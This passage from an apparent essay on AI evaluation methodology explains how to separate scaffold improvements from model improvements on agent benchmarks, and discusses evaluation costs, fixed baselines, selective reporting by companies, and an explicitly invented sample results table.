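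After a major scaffold upgrade, the evaluator should rerun a few older models. Suppose an organization tests each model twice on 200 self-contained tasks. It ran an older model in version 1.0 of its scaffold, then released version 2.0, with a larger token budget and better editing tools, and ran a newer model in that.

| Model | Direct output | Scaffold 1.0 | Scaffold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 60% | 71% (rerun) |
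| Newer model | 52% | not run | 74% |

Without the rerun, a chart of the agent scores would show a rise from 60% to 74%, and most readers would credit the newer model with 14 points of progress. The rerun splits the rise into two parts:

$$74-60=(74-71)+(71-60)=3+11$$

The scaffold added 11 points and the model added 3. At a flip rate of 10%, each difference has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the model's 3-point gain could be noise.

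The direct scores of 50% and 52% would have been a warning, but they couldn't have settled the question, because the newer model might have improved mainly at using tools, as Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did on SWE-bench. In that case, the direct scores would not have reflected most of the progress.

One rerun isn't enough to correct the whole chart. If version 2.0 raised a second older model's score by only four points, subtracting 11 from every new score would be wrong. The organization should start a new line on the chart for only the models it has run in version 2.0. If the older model is no longer available, the organization can instead run the newer one in version 1.0, if that version still works.

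### Objections

The cost of testing every model in both settings depends on which setting the benchmark already uses. On *AgentScript-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 1% as many tokens per task in direct output as it did as an agent without guidance, so adding direct output to a similar agent benchmark would barely raise token use. Adding agents to a direct-output benchmark costs much more. Zhang and colleagues' grid cost $215.79 for 1,800 trials, or 12 cents each, with short responses and a low step limit. Claude Opus 5 cost about 45 cents per trial in SimpleAgent. An evaluator who can't afford to run agents on every task can choose a random subset in advance, run them on it, and calculate the difference between settings from that subset alone.

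The costs also need a definition. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaves out the discount that providers give for repeated input, while Hamdi and colleagues include it. Agents resend most of their conversation at every step, so the discount can change the cost considerably. Vats and Golev quote a comparison from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper in which two scaffolds with the same model scored 5.7 points apart, but one used 65 times as many input tokens as the other. Resending might explain part of that difference in tokens.

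Some tasks don't fit in a direct prompt. For bug fixing, an evaluator can give every model the same selected files, as Jimenez and colleagues did in 2023. The selection reveals part of the answer, so the evaluator should publish the list of files and label the result as a fixed-context score. CORE-Bench Hard requires running code, so the baseline has to be a minimal scaffold. The difference then measures what a fuller scaffold adds to a command line, and readers shouldn't compare it with a $D$ measured from a direct-output baseline.

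A fixed scaffold will also become outdated, as SWE-agent may have. Evaluators can replace an old scaffold as long as they test a few models on both versions. Baltes and Treude suggest that a shared scaffold should have releases that researchers can pin exactly, open source code, support for both commercial and open-weight models, and extensions with their own version numbers. Six of the 11 scaffolds they checked, including Codex CLI and OpenHands, met all four requirements. The extensions matter mostly for experiments that add features, so a fixed baseline could do without them. A company that thinks the common scaffold understates its model's ability can add a third score from its own product. Epoch AI already lists some results from Claude Code and Codex alongside those from its own simple loop.

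Publishing two scores also lets a company advertise the better one, but anyone can check the claim if both scores are in the same table. It is harder to detect when a company tries many scaffolds and publishes only the best result. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each gets one run on 100 tasks with a flip rate of 10%. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the highest of the ten will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Zhang and colleagues accept that disclosure alone may not stop this selection. A company would prevent it for the main score by naming the scaffold before the runs begin. For any extra score, the company should report how many scaffolds it tried.

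### A sample results table

The results below are invented. The notes above such a table would list 200 self-contained tasks from version 1.2 of a benchmark, three trials per task, and a public scaffold (version 2.1) with a command line, no network access, and a limit of one million tokens and 30 minutes. They would also include the run dates and links to the prompts and outputs.

| Model | Direct output | Best of five direct samples | Scaffold 2.1 | Difference (scaffold minus direct) | Cost per trial: direct | Cost per trial: scaffold | Scaffold trials stopped by a limit |
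|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 72% | 75% | 78% | +6 | $0.08 | $0.40 | 1% |
| F | 58% | 66% | 79% | +21 | $0.07 | $0.35 | 2% |
| G | 64% | 69% | 61% | −3 | $0.12 | $0.60 | 18% |

For the third column, the evaluator sampled five programs independently and submitted one that passed the examples in the prompt. Five samples cost the same as one scaffold trial for each of these models, so the column shows how each model scores without feedback at the same cost as the agent. At a flip rate of 10%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.3 points.

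E and F are tied in the scaffold, but E is 14 points ahead in direct output. E is the better choice for someone who has to use the code without running it. For an agent, either model is suitable, and F is slightly cheaper, at $0.44 per solved task compared with $0.51.

F gained 21 points in the scaffold, but five direct samples would have gained eight points for the same money. The other 13 points are better evidence that F uses the tools well. The same comparison leaves E with a gain of only three points, just over twice the standard error.

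G did worse in the scaffold, where 18% of its trials hit a limit. It solved 74% of the trials it finished, but that figure is probably too high because the unfinished tasks are likely harder. The evaluator should rerun G with a larger budget before deciding that it is a poor agent. At the current limits, though, G solves more tasks in direct output at a fifth of the cost.
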